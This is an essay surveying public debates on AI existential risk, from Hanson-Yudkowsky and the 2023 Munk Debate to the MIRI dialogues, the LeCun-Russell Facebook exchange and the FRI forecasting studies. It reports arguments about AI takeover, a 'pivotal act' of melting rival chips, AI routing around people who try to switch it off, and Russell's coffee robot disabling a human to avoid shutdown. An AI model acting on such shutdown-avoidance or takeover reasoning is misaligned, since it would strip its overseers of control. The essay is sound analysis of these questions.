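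On stage, Hanson and Yudkowsky dropped the growth equations, Engelbart, and the argument over which concepts specialists had tested. They also dropped the question of whether AIs would spare humans if no one project pulled ahead. Yudkowsky noted this omission in his closing statement, after the audience had voted. Someone who heard only the live debate would have learned a good deal about whether one team could take over the world but very little about whether people would survive if none did.

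Hanson's summary, posted on 3 July, is clearer than either debate. It reduces the dispute to how powerful the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. He lists six reasons Yudkowsky gave for expecting powerful ones, answers each in a few sentences, and adds five reasons of his own for thinking they are rare. But Hanson had put the question in almost the same terms in December 2008, so it did not come out of the live debate. The summary is also clearer partly because it leaves out some of Yudkowsky's case. On stage Yudkowsky had stressed that an AI would run on far faster hardware than a brain and could edit its own code. Hanson excluded these advantages because every competing AI team would have them. That reply is reasonable, but it assumes much of what they disagreed about, because Yudkowsky expected the first working AI to be a prototype with no competitors of its kind.

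Listeners' remarks about delivery are anecdotes from a forum that Yudkowsky helped found. One listener found Hanson "hugely more effective" in the recording and noticed that he often restated Yudkowsky's last argument fairly before answering it, while Yudkowsky usually went straight to his reply. This listener admitted being less sympathetic to Yudkowsky beforehand and suspected that Hanson's microphone had made him louder. A second listener, who had spent at least 20 hours reading the 2008 posts, thought that Hanson used simpler analogies and that Yudkowsky packed in too much for the time, and wondered whether 90 minutes was enough for such an unintuitive subject.

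Chris Hallquist, by contrast, found Yudkowsky's spoken remarks a good, concise statement of his position. Having to speak briefly may have helped Yudkowsky. Hallquist still typed out long stretches of the remarks for *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, because he couldn't skim a recording and reads faster than most people talk.

### What the two men believed afterwards

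On stage, Yudkowsky called their disagreement embarrassing. Both knew a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which implies that ideally rational people who start from the same assumptions can't knowingly go on disagreeing, but they still disagreed. Hanson said in his closing statement that Yudkowsky might be right and that somebody should work on the problem, but he had already accepted both points in 2008.

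In June 2012 Yudkowsky complained that Hanson treated the farming and industrial revolutions as the one true analogy for AI, and that he had never managed to persuade Hanson otherwise. Hanson replied in February 2013 that this misdescribed his position, and that he used those revolutions only as weak evidence about how often growth suddenly speeds up. He granted that an AI's ability to redesign itself would be new, but argued that dozens of new factors had come and gone over the last few million years while growth had jumped only three times. More than four years after the 2008 posts, they were still correcting each other's accounts of what they had said. LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists another post by Hanson on the subject in 2014.

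Yudkowsky returned to the question in typed dialogues in 2021, and has since revised part of his view. He wrote that deep learning systems had scaled up and generalised much faster and earlier in the 2010s than he had argued to Hanson. He still expected a foom once AI was well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, but was less sure what would happen below it. He attributed the revision to the progress of AI and did not credit Hanson.

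## The Munk Debate on AI in Toronto, 2023

On 22 June 2023, a sold-out audience at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto voted on the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Four scientists then debated it for about an hour and a half, and the audience tried to vote again. This debate was about the existential risk itself, whereas Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated whether one AI project would pull ahead of the rest.

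Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* lists Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark as speaking for the resolution and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell against it. Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, and LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton, so listeners could not simply side with the better-qualified team. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, had helped lead the call for a pause in AI development. Mitchell studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute. Each speaker had six minutes to open and three for a rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of open discussion and then closing statements.

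### What the speakers argued

The chair, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed all four debaters beforehand for The Hub (2023). Tegmark told him that AI could wipe people out in three ways. An AI might pursue a goal that conflicts with ours and destroy us as a by-product, as people drove species extinct by cutting down rainforests for money. Someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible might order an obedient AI to do it. Or people might lose control without any attack, because companies, armies and governments run by AI would outcompete those run by humans. Tegmark described the same three routes on stage, according to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automated summary of the recording that garbles some names. He added that trial and error might make weaker technologies safe, but not superhuman intelligence.

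Bengio argued that the brain is a machine, so there is no scientific reason to think people can't build one as intelligent. He expected superhuman machines within a few years to a few decades, though he admitted that AI systems still reasoned badly and that fixing this might take a while. Once people knew how to build such machines, someone could use that knowledge to do harm, or could build a machine whose goal was to preserve itself. He considered losing control of our future an existential threat even if people survived.

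LeCun argued that making AI safe was "just another engineering problem". He compared asking in 2023 how to make human-level AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had built one. Engineers, he said, would start with systems much less intelligent than people, test them in isolation and make them smarter step by step, with objectives and limits that kept them subservient. He saw no reason for an intelligent machine to want power, because he thought the human urge to dominate came from our evolution as a social species, and said orangutans don't have it. He also argued that if criminals had powerful AI, the far more numerous good people would have better AI, and that people would not build AI if it proved impossible to make safe.

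Mitchell thought that machines of this kind were too far off to take seriously as a threat. She also denied that a machine could outwit humanity and yet misunderstand a request so badly that it solved climate change by killing everyone. She argued that terrorists can already find instructions for weapons online, and that the complexity of modern society makes it very hard for any group to kill everybody. She said unfounded warnings would draw attention away from disinformation and job losses and could hold back useful AI in medicine and education.

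LeCun and Mitchell both opposed the resolution but agreed on little else. In the scheme of Cappelen and colleagues, Mitchell relied on scientific barriers, while LeCun relied on alignment and, failing that, on a refusal to build unsafe systems. LeCun expected human-level AI and Mitchell did not expect it in the foreseeable future, but a listener convinced by either of them could vote against the resolution. Bengio and Tegmark held nearly the same view as each other, so they gave listeners one line of argument for voting yes.

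### Three figures for the same vote

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the resolution and 33% opposed it. Griffiths also asked whether people might change their minds depending on what they heard, and 92% said yes. He later said this might be a record for the series.

Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun*, reports that the voting system broke down during the closing vote and that the organisers later asked people for their votes by email. An attendee recalled that the voting page would not load. Griffiths asked for a show of hands but apparently couldn't see a clear majority. Three different figures for the final shift have circulated since.

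| Fall in support | Where the figure comes from | Share of each side that would have to switch |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | The result that Munk Debates publishes | 9% |
| 4 points | Global Nerdy, a blog, a week after the debate | 12% |
| 6 points | 61% to 39%, shown on screen in the video | 18% |

Munk Debates' results page, *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), gives a swing of three points and names the side against as the winner. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reported four points, and so did a tally that a commenter on von Wendt's post copied from the organisers. That tally showed support falling from 67% to 64% but credited the winners with a 4% gain, which the commenter attributed to rounding. This is plausible, because a fall from 67.4% to 63.6% would round to four points even though the rounded percentages differ by only three. The 61% appeared briefly without explanation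 after Griffiths had announced the technical trouble, so it may have come from a small number of votes or from the fault itself.

The last column of the table applies the switching formula for audience votes. Support started at 67%, so if only about 9% of each side switched, roughly six people in every hundred would leave the majority and three would join it, lowering support by three points. The underdog effect is enough to explain the official result, even if both sides argued equally well.

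Munk Debates (2023) mistakenly announced in a news note that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, but that figure is the net shift. By the same arithmetic, if 9% of each side switched, then 9% of the audience changed their minds.

Another problem with the email vote is that nobody outside the organisation knows how many people replied. If 300 people picked at random from the hall had answered, chance could have moved the figure by about five points either way. People who answer an email are also not a random sample. Suppose nobody changed their mind, but half of the opponents replied and only 44% of the supporters did, perhaps because the opponents had enjoyed the evening more. The final count would then be 64% to 36%, as in the copied tally.

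Von Wendt, who sides with Bengio and Tegmark, suspected that they did worse than the official figure. He counted raised hands among the people seated behind the stage and found almost a tie. If both sides had switched at the same rate, half of each would have had to change their minds to produce a tie, so a real tie would mean that LeCun and Mitchell had been much more persuasive. But he counted only part of the audience, and nobody recorded how those people had voted at the start.

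Some of the audience may also have misunderstood the question. One viewer noticed that nobody defined "existential threat" until partway through the debate. Some of the 67% may have meant only that AI worried them. If so, part of the fall came from people who learned what they had agreed to. Caplan made the same complaint about his own debate.

### How the sides talked past each other

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, published a written analysis of the debate five days later. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years at more than 10%, so he sided with Bengio and Tegmark, but he criticised all four speakers. He listed five ways they had failed to argue about the same thing.

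LeCun disagreed with Bengio and Tegmark about whether to count future safety work when judging the threat from AI. LeCun denied that there was a threat because engineers would deal with it, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to admit the threat so that somebody would deal with it. Byrnes compared this to fires in a city. They rarely spread, so an outsider can say they aren't much of a problem, but the fire chief thinks about them all day. Bengio came close to identifying the confusion on stage when he told LeCun that proposing solutions implies "there is a problem that needs to be fixed", a remark quoted in *Munk Debate on AI*, a short forum post. Byrnes thought this confusion explained only a little of the disagreement, and it doesn't apply to Mitchell, who rejected the threat for other reasons.

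The speakers also drifted into arguing about when dangerous AI would arrive and whether large language models would lead to it, neither of which was in the resolution. Mitchell spoke only of the "foreseeable future" without saying how many years that covers. Byrnes was more annoyed with Bengio, who Byrnes thought had nearly conceded that the worry depends on superhuman AI arriving within 20 years. Byrnes pointed out that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, everyone would still call it an existential threat.

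Byrnes's third complaint was that both sides made real arguments in ways that also set a mood. He didn't list examples, but they are easy to find. Tegmark opened with the growing destructive power of technology, from rocks to bombs to nuclear weapons, which prepares an audience to be afraid before he has said anything about how AI would kill people. Mitchell compared warnings about AI to unfounded fears about vaccines, which makes the people who give them look like cranks. Byrnes thought arguing this way was probably a bad way to find the truth, though a good way to win a debate.

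The speakers also kept mixing policy into the question. LeCun argued in his opening that companies should share their AI systems openly, and Mitchell warned about the downsides of severe restrictions. Someone can believe that AI might cause extinction and still oppose a ban, as Byrnes did when he weakly opposed a recently proposed ban on large training runs. *Munk Debate on AI* argued that the speakers' real disagreement was about policy, and suggested debating whether to slow AI research or release the most advanced models openly. Tegmark had said on stage that his side was arguing only that the risk was not zero, and LeCun had called it negligible, two claims that are compatible if read literally.

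Mitchell argued in both her opening and closing statements that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI is already doing. Byrnes replied that by that logic every problem distracts from every other, and that the two sets of problems overlap, since it is hard to inspect what a large trained system is doing in either case. He also said the argument assumes that the resolution is false, because a 10% chance of extinction would deserve attention even if it were a distraction. A commenter objected that public attention is limited and that people are right to demand good priorities. Byrnes agreed that such trade-offs exist, but replied that the right priorities depend on whether the risk is closer to 10% or to almost nothing. That seems right, so the distraction argument adds little to a debate about the size of the risk.

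### What the disagreement rests on

Byrnes thought LeCun was confident mainly because he believed he knew, in outline, how to build a human-level AI that stays subservient. Byrnes expected that design to produce machines that pursue their own ends without caring about people. If LeCun accepted this, several of his other arguments would fail too. For example, his argument that good people could use powerful, well-behaved AI to stop criminals assumes that someone knows how to build such AI.

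LeCun's interview with The Hub fits this account. When Griffiths asked which of his opponents' arguments made him think twice, LeCun named the problem of designing AI for safety. He said he had a potential solution, but that nobody had built it and "we don't know if it works", and ended by saying he was not worried. He also called systems like ChatGPT intrinsically unsafe and granted that if scaling them up led to human-level intelligence, the result would be unsafe too, but he didn't believe it would. Whether scaling would get there is probably the best crux to come out of the event, because the progress of AI can test it. When Griffiths asked what he would need to see to become concerned, LeCun explained why he disagreed with Hinton but didn't name anything that would change his mind.

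With Mitchell, Byrnes would have tried to get agreement on four points:

- Nobody should be 99% sure that a given advance in AI is more than 30 years away. Thirty years before the debate, the methods behind today's systems were obscure. Researchers are also working on many approaches other than language models, which Byrnes, like Mitchell, considered a dead end.
- Thirty years is part of the foreseeable future. People plan pensions, cities and climate policy over longer periods.
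- Knowing what people want is different from wanting it too. A clever sociopath understands that murder is wrong and is not moved by it, and an AI could be the same.
- A threat can be real before anyone has a tested mathematical model of it. If astronomers saw a fleet of alien ships approaching, it would be absurd to call the danger negligible for lack of such a model.

The third point directly answers Mitchell's claim that a superintelligent machine would understand our requests. Commenters on von Wendt's post were frustrated that neither Bengio nor Tegmark had made this point when she gave them the chance. The other points are weaker. Mitchell never put a number on her confidence, so the 99% is Byrnes's guess. In the alien example everyone can see the ships, but Mitchell's complaint was that nobody has yet seen anything like superintelligence, so she could accept the principle without agreeing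 that it applies to AI.

Von Wendt concluded from Mitchell's performance that she did not know the standard arguments for AI risk. Byrnes, who had discussed them with her on Twitter, said she did. Judging what speakers know from what they manage to say in a few minutes can therefore be misleading.

In the comments under Byrnes's post, one reader complained that Bengio and Tegmark had given no clear, step-by-step story in the debate of how a catastrophe would happen. Byrnes replied that the details belong in longer discussions and that a debater only has to show that extinction deserves consideration. He would argue that we are on course to build AIs that work like a new intelligent species, that we have no reliable way to tell whether they mean us well, and that there will eventually be billions of them with robot bodies. Another reader called this the most convincing version of the argument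 he had heard, but he still did not believe that extinction would follow.

### Reactions and later positions

Viewers who already had a side mostly kept it. Von Wendt, who had expected an easy win, explained the result by Mitchell's dismissiveness, which he thought made LeCun look like a moderate, and by her point that people have always feared new technology, which was familiar to everyone while the case for AI risk was not. He admitted that he was speculating and heavily biased. A commenter who rated LeCun and Mitchell's arguments more highly than von Wendt did still moved towards Bengio, because the other two had only made points the commenter already knew and agreed with. Another viewer suspected that the Toronto audience had moved the other way because the news had carried many warnings about AI but few detailed replies. These last two remarks suggest that novelty matters more than which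 side is ahead, but they are anecdotes from people who follow the subject closely.

Some thought the vote was irrelevant. One commenter argued that the debate helped make extinction a respectable subject for public disagreement, after years of discussion mostly on a few forums and Twitter. A sceptic about AI doom found the arguments shallow on all sides but thought the debate was a decent introduction for newcomers. A before-and-after vote can't measure either benefit. But the debate can't have done much to make the subject respectable, because the heads of the leading AI companies had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction a few weeks earlier, and two thirds of the audience already agreed with the resolution when they arrived.

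After the debate, von Wendt recorded Bengio as putting the existential risk from AI at 10% to 50%. An unsigned comment under his post, evidently from Bengio, explained that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. It also said that Bengio had read some AI safety papers for about a decade but had only recently begun to write about the subject, whereas von Wendt had credited him with years of research. If an attentive viewer could mistake a forecast about superhuman AI for an estimate of existential risk, many people in the hall may have done so too. Von Wendt was able to correct his table, but the audience had no way to check what they had heard.

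Bengio described on stage how he had changed his mind before the debate. He had thought superhuman AI was a long way off until he saw ChatGPT and GPT-4. Mitchell had seen the same systems and had not changed her view. CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021) records that she debated the computer scientist Stuart Russell in February 2021 on whether the quest for true AI was "one of the great existential risks of our time". Russell argued that it was. The systems of 2023 could have changed her mind only if she had seen them as a step towards superhuman intelligence.

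LeCun bet in his interview that language models like ChatGPT would disappear within five years, replaced by systems that are easier to control and can reason and plan. That prediction can be checked in the middle of 2028.

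## The written dialogues of Yudkowsky, Ngo and Christiano, 2021

Nearly two years before the Toronto debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about AI in writing with people who also worried about it, though less than he did. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, lists twelve chatroom logs dated between 5 September and 27 November 2021. His main opponents were Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, and Paul Christiano, who had earlier led safety research there. At least eight other people took part, including Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated the talks with Ngo. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, lightly edited the logs and posted them as *2021 MIRI Conversations*.

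The dialogues moved at roughly the speed of conversation but left a written record. Ngo and Yudkowsky usually answered each other within a few minutes. They planned their first session as two 90-minute stretches, with a break for spectators to post comments. A free-for-all about forecasting technology was slower and lasted ten days. Ngo and Soares also kept running summaries in shared documents, where others could reply.

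MIRI left the logs raw to give readers a fairly unfiltered view of how such debates go. It gave no reason for typing instead of talking, and Yudkowsky called the format experimental. With text, nobody had to transcribe a recording, and onlookers could follow without interrupting.

### How hard it is to make a powerful AI safe

Yudkowsky expected that once someone built an AI with general abilities like a person's, only a few groups would have the technology for the first three months to two years. After that, many more would have it, and one careless group could destroy the world. The first groups would therefore have to use their AI to stop everyone else, which he called a "pivotal act". His example was building tiny self-replicating machines that melt the chips AI runs on. He said he did not plan to do this and chose the example to show how much power a pivotal act needs. An AI that powerful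 has to search through possible plans and pick the ones that work, and he thought any such AI would be very dangerous by default.

Soares compared a good plan to a laser aimed at a small, distant target. The plan has to include ways to refocus the beam in fog and redirect it when mirrors are in the way. People who try to switch the AI off are another obstacle, like the fog. An AI that is good at getting past obstacles will tend to get past these people too, unless its makers somehow build in an exception.

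Ngo agreed that an arbitrarily capable AI would be very hard to control, but he expected AIs to do most of the safety research before they became that capable. He argued that people want power mainly because they evolved to compete for it. An AI trained to answer questions might understand the world much better than people do and still not try to take it over.

### One thread from the first session

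About fifteen minutes into the first session, Ngo proposed a different pivotal act, which was to have AI make progress on safety research faster than people can. Yudkowsky answered that this was one of the more dangerous things to ask for, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. Ngo said this looked like a crux for him.

Ngo then turned to a simpler case, an AI that proves theorems. He thought it could far surpass human mathematicians without having any goals in the real world. He cited as evidence GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do some reasoning but hardly pursued goals at all. Yudkowsky conceded that if one machine-checkable proof could save the world, a fairly shallow system might be able to produce it, and said he would want researchers to work on that at once. But he knew of no such proof, and he thought the abilities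 that would help have too much in common with the dangerous ones. He compared this to how training a system to drive red cars well also brings it very close to driving blue cars.

The argument stalled when Ngo asked what proving theorems and taking over the world have in common. Yudkowsky said he had not had much luck explaining this to anyone. He argued instead that people who don't know the answer will predictably think the abilities are easier to separate than they are. Ngo replied that ignorance can also cause the opposite mistake, because people lump together abilities they don't understand. Yudkowsky agreed, so ignorance alone supported neither side. He gave the example of someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears and would therefore assume that anything able to see could also hear.

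Text helped most when Ngo and Yudkowsky needed to state a position precisely. Before the break, Ngo typed a summary of Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky reminded him that the claim was about what would probably happen first, not what is possible in principle, and Ngo offered to change the wording. After the break, Ngo asked for a summary of his own view. Yudkowsky doubted he could give one without caricature, because he could not see what theorem proving had to do with safety research. Ngo explained that his real interest was scientific problems and that he had started with theorems because they were a clearer case. They worked out three reasons why handing science to an AI would be riskier than handing it mathematics: people have to understand and judge the results, the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it may have to plan experiments. Ngo guessed the first two before Yudkowsky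 stated them.

Ngo and Yudkowsky once put numbers on their disagreement. Ngo imagined an AI that reasons well for a few days but loses track after a week because nobody trained it to remember for longer. Yudkowsky recalled a language model that had trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and then handled about 4,000. Ngo found a tenfold increase unsurprising but would have been a little surprised by a hundredfold one, which would not have surprised Yudkowsky.

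Yudkowsky then asked what anyone would do with an AI weakened in this way, which returned them to the crux Ngo had named two and a half hours earlier. Ngo still answered that they would use it for safety research, and he admitted that his ideas about pivotal acts were not very specific.

Because the debate was in writing, both men could repair some of this later. When Yudkowsky reread the log, he noticed that he often seemed to be dodging Ngo's questions, having arrived with his own points to make. He also asked readers not to present any one of his arguments as his main one, since he chose them to suit whatever the other person found hard to accept. On 25 September Ngo set out more of his own beliefs in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, having spent much of the debate "poking Eliezer about his views". He began with chess and other challenges that computers had mastered with far less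 general ability than people had expected them to need. Rohin Shah, another participant, wrote a summary of the dispute that opened a further dialogue with Yudkowsky in November, and the Alignment Newsletter (2022) carried a revised version. Speakers in a stage debate have no chance to reread and revise in this way. But Ngo and Yudkowsky were still arguing about how much a shallow system could achieve when they finished their exchange on 4 October.

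### Gradual progress or a jump

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how suddenly AI would become powerful. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute to Yudkowsky's blog debate with Hanson in 2008. A student summary, *MIRI Conversations*, calls the two camps gradualists and catastrophists.

In a 2018 essay, Christiano had predicted that world output would double in some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% annual growth, so even his "slow" scenario would be an enormous upheaval, though people would see it coming. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

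Christiano's main argument was that before anyone can build an incredibly capable AI, someone can build a slightly worse one and has a strong incentive to do so. If a company can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, another company could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would merely transform the economy, and made huge profits in the meantime.

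Yudkowsky answered that a slightly worse design can have a far smaller effect. No company with 95% of Amazon's ideas is worth 10% as much as Amazon. His other comparison was a nuclear pile, in which each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the one before:

neutrons after n generations = (neutrons at the start) × kⁿ

After 10,000 generations, about one neutron in 22,000 is left if k is 0.999, but there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start if k is 1.001. Yudkowsky thought an AI that improves itself could cross a similar threshold. In his view, a mediocre self-improver would still come before a great one, but perhaps by only a month or an hour.

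The comparison between chimpanzees and people, which Yudkowsky had already used against Hanson, came up again. Christiano's essay argued that people have had so much more impact than chimpanzees because evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees useful. AI companies try to make every system as useful as they can, so he expected usefulness to rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replied that the example still shows AI designers could stumble on a similarly small change with a huge effect. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows how likely such a discovery is.

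In these replies, Yudkowsky quoted Christiano's essay and answered it passage by passage for more than four hours, so readers can check each reply against Christiano's words. At one point he admitted he had no idea what one of Christiano's arguments was leading to and could not restate it as Christiano would. An essay can't clear up that kind of confusion, but Christiano then joined the chat and debated Yudkowsky directly.

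### Whether anyone changed their mind

The participants made concessions on side issues. In October Yudkowsky posted an item that he called "an iota of evidence" for Christiano's view over his own. Later he posted a report that a system called EfficientZero had learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. He thought this might refute Christiano, but added that he was having trouble finding out how many frames an earlier system had needed. He and Christiano still ended 2021 with opposing forecasts, so their main dispute remained unresolved.

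Readers may have moved more. One commenter wrote that people had shifted towards Yudkowsky "on average, and significantly so", based on a poll that a reader posted under the first dialogue with Christiano. Respondents rated their views before and after reading on a scale from 1 (Christiano) to 9 (Yudkowsky). Among 35 respondents, the mean rose from 5.2 to 6.06 and the median from 5 to 7.

The group started near the middle of the scale, so the underdog effect can't explain the shift. The poll has other weaknesses:

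- People found the form underneath the dialogue, so most of them were probably recalling their earlier view.
- They had read a long technical log, the third in a series, and then followed a link in the comments. Few readers do that.
- There was no control group, and averages from 35 people don't show whether chance could have produced the shift.
- Yudkowsky did most of the arguing. One commenter saw no reason why anyone would move towards Christiano, who had mostly described his beliefs in order to find a bet.

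Another commenter was unsurprised for a similar reason, saying that people who read a book predictably move towards its thesis. Not everyone was persuaded by the dialogue. One respondent found it too confusing to learn anything from, and another reader thought Yudkowsky was avoiding bets. The poll also asked about sudden progress, not extinction, and Yudkowsky insisted that gradual progress would end in extinction too.

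### The Olympiad forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find events for which their theories implied different odds. Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano should expect ordinary programmers to earn $10 million a year, or someone to spend $10 trillion on training one AI model. Christiano expected neither before the dangerous period. He was willing to bet on very fast economic growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet until just before the world ended.

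They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students get six hard problems over two days. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which Christiano posted in early 2022, gives the terms. Christiano put the probability that an AI built before the contest could win gold in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 at 8%, under the time limits and other conditions of an existing challenge. Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more, but set aside the challenge's rule that the AI must be open source. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined by a rule based on the problems' positions and subjects.

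Christiano scored the forecasts by comparing the probabilities that each man had given to what happened:

- gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit of credit for Yudkowsky
- no gold: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits for Christiano

One bit of evidence doubles the odds, so someone who at first trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally would, after a gold medal, put the odds at two to one for Yudkowsky. A commenter objected that this was far too much, and Christiano largely agreed, because neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought carefully about the question.

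In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that experimental language models had solved the same five problems out of six, just enough for gold, according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). An OpenAI researcher quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025) said that its model had worked under the contestants' rules, without tools or the internet. The terms of Christiano's bet with Yudkowsky still caused some confusion. In *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market on the bet, Christiano had to explain that he meant an AI built before the contest, whereas Yudkowsky had once spoken of the end of 2025. According to a comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the market resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed the result.

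Yudkowsky won, but he too had thought a gold medal unlikely, or at least had not claimed a probability above 16%. Christiano had said in advance that a gold might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, and that he would raise it less if the AI could not solve the hardest problems. The AI solved five of the six problems. Epoch AI judged those five no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth much harder than anything AI had solved before. Epoch AI's earlier piece *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that a Google system had solved four of the six problems in 2024. Going from four to five in a year looks fairly gradual, so the medal seems to be weak evidence of a jump.

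Christiano had also warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, and both men were optimistic about similar methods. By the time the result came in, one reader had lost track of which theories the bet was supposed to test.

### LeCun and Russell on Facebook, 2019

In 2019 Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an article arguing that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. LeCun shared it on Facebook, and Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and others answered in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces that exchange.

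Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, but the robot has a button that disables the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a switch-off is p, leaving the person alone is worth 1 − p on average and pressing the button is worth 1. The robot therefore presses the button however small p is, even if it has no survival instinct.

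LeCun replied that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards. In the same example, a penalty c for pressing the button lowers the value of pressing it to 1 − c, and the robot leaves the person alone if c is larger than p. LeCun added that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, and that people could correct its objective later. He also said that even a very intelligent machine is open to physical attack, and that a specialised machine could defeat a rogue one. Zador thought that killing people was a possible but unnatural and risky solution to the robot's problem.

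The toy example works as Russell said, and adding one term fixes it, as LeCun said. They disagreed about whether designers can find all the terms that matter in the real world. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks. Russell took this as proof that a company had given a powerful system the wrong objective, while LeCun saw an ordinary mistake that people had noticed and corrected.

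Bengio kept the thread focused by summarising both sides. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but Russell might not. Near the end, LeCun listed four points on which they perhaps agreed, including that nobody can predict all the effects of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that is powerful, badly designed and impossible to correct. Bengio answered that more powerful systems would leave less time to notice mistakes. The two men stated the main disagreement more clearly than the Munk speakers did four years later, although the Facebook thread had no time limit and no audience vote.

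*Review of debate on instrumental convergence between LeCun* concluded that nobody had significantly changed their mind and that the thread might confuse newcomers. Another reader found the thread useful for understanding experts who aren't worried, but called a Facebook thread "a terrible format for a public debate" and said they would never have come across it if it hadn't been copied elsewhere. LeCun used the same example of unambitious orangutans on Facebook in 2019 and on stage in Toronto in 2023. By 2023, Bengio had gone from mediating to siding with Russell, but he attributed the change to ChatGPT and GPT-4.

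## Months of structured argument between forecasters and AI experts

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has run two projects in which people argued about AI risk for weeks or months, mostly in writing, while FRI recorded their probabilities. In the second project, FRI asked all the participants the same question at the start and at the end, and specified both the event and the date. The dialogues between Yudkowsky, Ngo and Christiano were also careful, but nobody asked all the participants the same question before and after.

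### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and 89 were experts. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. FRI rewarded accurate forecasts and written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The second reward encouraged people to persuade others only of things that were true, but nobody will know for decades which arguments about extinction by 2100 made forecasts more accurate.

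The two groups finished far apart on AI, and neither persuaded the other much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for nuclear war and biological risks, but the difference was much larger for AI.

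Some readers blamed the tournament. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, a participant who was worried about AI, admitted that he was unprepared to explain why he disagreed with people who thought recent AI progress was hype. He had spent so long on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that smart people held that view. Another participant noticed that comments and chat messages became less frequent over the months.

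### Eight weeks in 2023

FRI designed its second project partly to answer these complaints. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration on AI alone, with 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasons well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well. FRI found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

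Participants could earn an hourly wage for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics first read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on how AI might transform this century. Most of the discussion took place on a private online forum, where moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when people became combative.

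Every two weeks each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. FRI moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls, or a little over three hours per participant. Most sceptics also attended three one-hour question sessions with AI risk experts. The calls and sessions therefore took up less than a tenth of the median sceptic's time on the project. Because everyone used both the forum and the calls, the project can't show which did more to change people's minds.

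All 22 participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined such a catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or world output stays below $1 trillion a year. This definition leaves out a future in which many people survive but AI is in control.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
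|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one more only corrected a typing error. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they did not move clearly in either direction.

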